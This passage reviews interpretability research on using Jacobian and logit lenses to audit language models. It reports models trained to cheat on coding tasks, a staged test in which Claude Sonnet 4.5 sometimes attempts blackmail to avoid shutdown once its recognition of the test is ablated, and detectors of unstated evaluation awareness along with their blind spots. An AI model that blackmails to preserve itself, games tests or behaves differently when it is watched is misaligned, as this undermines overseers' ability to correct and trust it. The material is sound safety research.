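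Nanda considers this a strong result because finding the objective had taken many researchers a while. But the researchers who read the lens output already knew which words to look for. Most of the other top tokens were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant", so someone without that knowledge would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among them.

The other model organism, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It was made in three stages: training on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and safety training. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to the starting model and to the version from each stage, forcing each response to begin with "I". They then counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readouts' top ten. Such words were almost absent for the starting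 model but common for the three later versions, even when the task was just to write a credit-card number validator.

The words were already common after the first stage, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, so they may partly reflect what the model had read about rather than an intention to deceive the user. The count rose after reinforcement learning and fell somewhat after safety training, and these later changes fit the changes in behaviour better. None of the versions showed the signal on prompts that didn't involve code.

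Nanda worries that this kind of training makes a model think about its narrow subject all the time, which would make detection unrealistically easy. Training can also make detection harder. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 small models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens recovered the quirk better from models that had kept more of their general abilities. The lens's performance correlated with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.76. They didn't run this comparison with the Jacobian lens, but the result shows that a detection rate can depend on how researchers built the model organism.

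### Removing "fake" and "fictional" from a staged scenario

The main attempt to confirm an explanation uses a well-known test scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. As the model read the emails, the readouts contained "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". Readouts from early in the prompt also contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognized the scenario as staged.

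Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition helped prevent blackmail. They took the tokens that ranked in the top 20 anywhere in six versions of the prompt and chose 28 related to artificial scenarios, including "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". They ablated the J-lens vectors for these tokens at every position in the middle layers and ran each version 30 times.

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
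|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the ablation had no effect, all 13 attempts would fall among the ablated runs only about 1 time in 10,000. The model still declined in 93% of the ablated runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognizing the test is only one of the causes of the good behaviour.

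Nanda's concern about ablations and long responses applies here. The model may act differently only because it no longer writes words such as "fake". He suspects that banning those words from the output would also have made the model mention a test much less often.

He still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the 29% of runs (about 52) where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the ablated model's rate of 7%, about four of those runs should have included an attempt. None did, which counts somewhat against Nanda's simpler explanation. But runs where the unmodified model doesn't mention a test may differ in other ways from runs where ablation prevents it from doing so.

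The ablated runs were also compared only with unmodified runs. Removing 28 vectors at every position could disrupt the model in general, and an equally large ablation of vectors for unrelated words would show how much of the effect comes from that disruption.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues has a better control. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. The model then became more honest even on tasks that were not interrupted. On a test of whether it admitted to fabricating a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model's score at 0.25, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase. Nanda's objection still applies, because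 the model may need some of the suppressed words to write an honest report.

### Three tools for an auditing agent

Reading lens output by hand takes too long for large audits, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could use it. They gave the agent six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. The agent could request a readout at any token position and had to decide whether each claim was true. Another model scored its answers from 0 to 10, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence. Because the claims were supplied, the task did not test whether the agent could discover new ones.

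The agent used one of three tools: the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). With the Jacobian lens, it saw the top 25 tokens at a single layer. An NLA is trained to describe an activation in ordinary text from which the activation can be reconstructed.

Compared with the sparse autoencoder, the lens led to modestly better scores on four claims and a worse score on one. Compared with the NLA, it did about equally well on four of the six transcripts, which covered evaluation awareness, planning in poetry, misreported tool calls and a model that kept writing an answer it had found to be wrong. On the other two, it did much worse:

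| Transcript | Jacobian lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives an even number, which earns a reward, when asked for an odd one | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Model answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

The correct answers came from an earlier study that used NLAs, which gives the NLA a large advantage. In the Russian example, the claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before any cultural clue, such as the word "vodka", appeared. The agent with the lens found no words specific to Russian at those positions and answered no. Either the lens missed something or the NLA described something that wasn't there, and the comparison can't show which.

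The number example has a different problem, which is that one word can't express the whole claim. The readouts contained "reward", but the claim was that the model registered having achieved a hidden goal and suspected an evaluation. The agent called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive", which earned a low score but was a reasonable answer from a list of words.

### Detectors of evaluation awareness

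A detector turns a readout into a score, which makes its errors measurable. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Gurnee and colleagues built a detector for unstated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. Its score is the average log-probability that the lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with an NLA-based detector, which had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions. The lens score distinguished these positions from a sample of 594 others with an AUC of 0.853.

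As expected, the score fell on all 11 sets of test prompts when researchers rewrote them to look more like real use, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. However, only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

Even with an AUC of 0.853, most flags would be false alarms because positive cases are so rare. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 198 positions would also flag about 7% of the rest, giving around 99 correct flags and 6,600 incorrect ones. This calculation assumes the NLA's verdicts are correct, which nobody has established.

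In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted a label for evaluation awareness that didn't depend on another interpretability method. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. On requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench, the symbol appeared 5% of the time, and 94% of the time when the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation. When the prompt stated the opposite, the rate was below 1% on every dataset tested.

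They then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They tested 22 ways of scoring Jacobian lens readouts, ten linear probes, and Activation Oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The best results came from the position just before the model began to reason:

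| Test set | Best lens score | "Fictional" and "simulation" score | Best probe | Best Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

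Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The lens has the highest median, but it came first on only one of the four sets, and that figure is the best of 22 attempts on the same data. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, which is higher than any of the methods achieves.

The words "fictional" and "simulation" may have done poorly partly because they detect something different from the § symbol. They suit a staged scenario like the blackmail test, while the symbol mostly marks questions that look like exams. It appeared on nearly all MMLU questions but rarely on harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues got their best score by using a longer list of words about evaluation and subtracting the score for words about deployment.

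In another test, described in a forum comment, the commenter used a published Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that only weighs the words in the transcript. This lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test doesn't establish that the lens adds anything to reading the transcript. In a control with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance, although the reported interval (0.532 to 0.659) lies above 0.5. This is one person's informal report about one model, so it is much weaker evidence than a full study, but few of the other tests include a text-only baseline.

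The lens did better in a small test of factual knowledge. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 29 questions that Minerva-7B answered incorrectly. For 25 of them, the lens indicated that the correct answer was present in the activations. A linear probe gave the same indication for 14 in the same layers and for 18 at its best layer, though the difference between 25 and 18 is small enough to be due to chance. The probe also gave false positives on 4 or 5 of 20 control questions. Detecting a specific fact may be easier than detecting evaluation awareness, because the investigator knows exactly which word to look for.

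### Measuring uncertainty by steering

A model may also be unsure of an answer that it states confidently. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, estimate this uncertainty by measuring how hard they have to push the activations before the answer changes. At the last token of the question, they find the word that most often ranks first in the readouts of the last ten layers. They then steer all ten layers towards and away from that word, increasing the push from 1% to 50% of the activation's length in steps of 1%. The causal robustness margin is the smallest push that changes the answer's meaning.

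Across three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and five sets of questions, correct answers had larger average margins than incorrect ones in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia set TriviaQA, the average was 0.151 for correct answers and 0.047 for incorrect ones. Using the margin to detect wrong answers gave an AUC between 0.56 and 0.75.

By itself, the margin often does worse than measures that don't require access to activations. On TriviaQA, it scored between 0.71 and 0.75, while the entropy of the model's token probabilities scored between 0.78 and 0.83. Komanduri and colleagues therefore tested adding the margin to three output-based measures, which raised the AUC in 37 of 45 comparisons. The largest gains came from combining it with self-consistency, which measures how often repeated answers agree. On medical exam questions, adding it to either of the two measures based on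 token probabilities lowered the AUC for all three models.

They also trained the models on facts about selected people and things, then measured the margins again. On these subjects, Llama's accuracy rose from 11% to 55% and its average margin rose from 0.042 to 0.060. On subjects left out of the training, its margin fell slightly. Both changes are what we would expect if the margin reflects how well a model knows something. But Qwen2.5-7B's margin rose almost as much on the subjects left out (0.016) as on those included (0.018), so most of its increase may be a general effect of training.

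Komanduri and colleagues show that sensitivity to these pushes gives some information about whether an answer is correct. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show whether this result depends on the J-lens vectors. If random pushes worked equally well, the margin would measure how fragile the answer is in general and would depend little on the word in the readout.

### When the relevant word doesn't appear

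An absence of suspicious words in the readout is much weaker evidence than their presence. The experiments on line breaks and passages in other languages showed that a model can use information that doesn't appear in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a harmful behaviour could also be missing from the readout if training had reinforced it until it became automatic. They therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that a sophisticated plan would have to appear there.

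The idea may also have no single token, so the lens could show only scattered fragments or nothing recognizable. A detector that looks for a fixed list of words can miss even more, since the model may represent the idea with a word that isn't on the list. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret the top tokens, and they don't know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognize.

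The more often the lens detects a thought that is present, the more an empty readout should reassure an investigator. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has recognized a test. If the lens shows a relevant word in 60% of cases where the model has recognized one and in 10% of cases where it hasn't, an empty readout lowers the probability of recognition to 31%. If the lens detected recognition in 95% of cases instead of 60%, the probability would fall to 5%. Nobody knows how often the lens detects unstated reasoning in ordinary use.

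*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses readouts to check whether a model believes facts inserted in its prompt. The model had been rewarded in training for not citing the tag around an inserted fact, so the researchers could no longer trust its answers to show what it believed. Instead, they counted words related to falsity in its readouts and found no evidence that it regarded the inserted facts as false. This result is consistent with belief, but training a model not to mention something might also change how the model represents it, and a lens fitted to the original model could miss the new form. The result would be more convincing if the same lens reliably showed words like "false" when the trained model read other statements that it clearly rejects.
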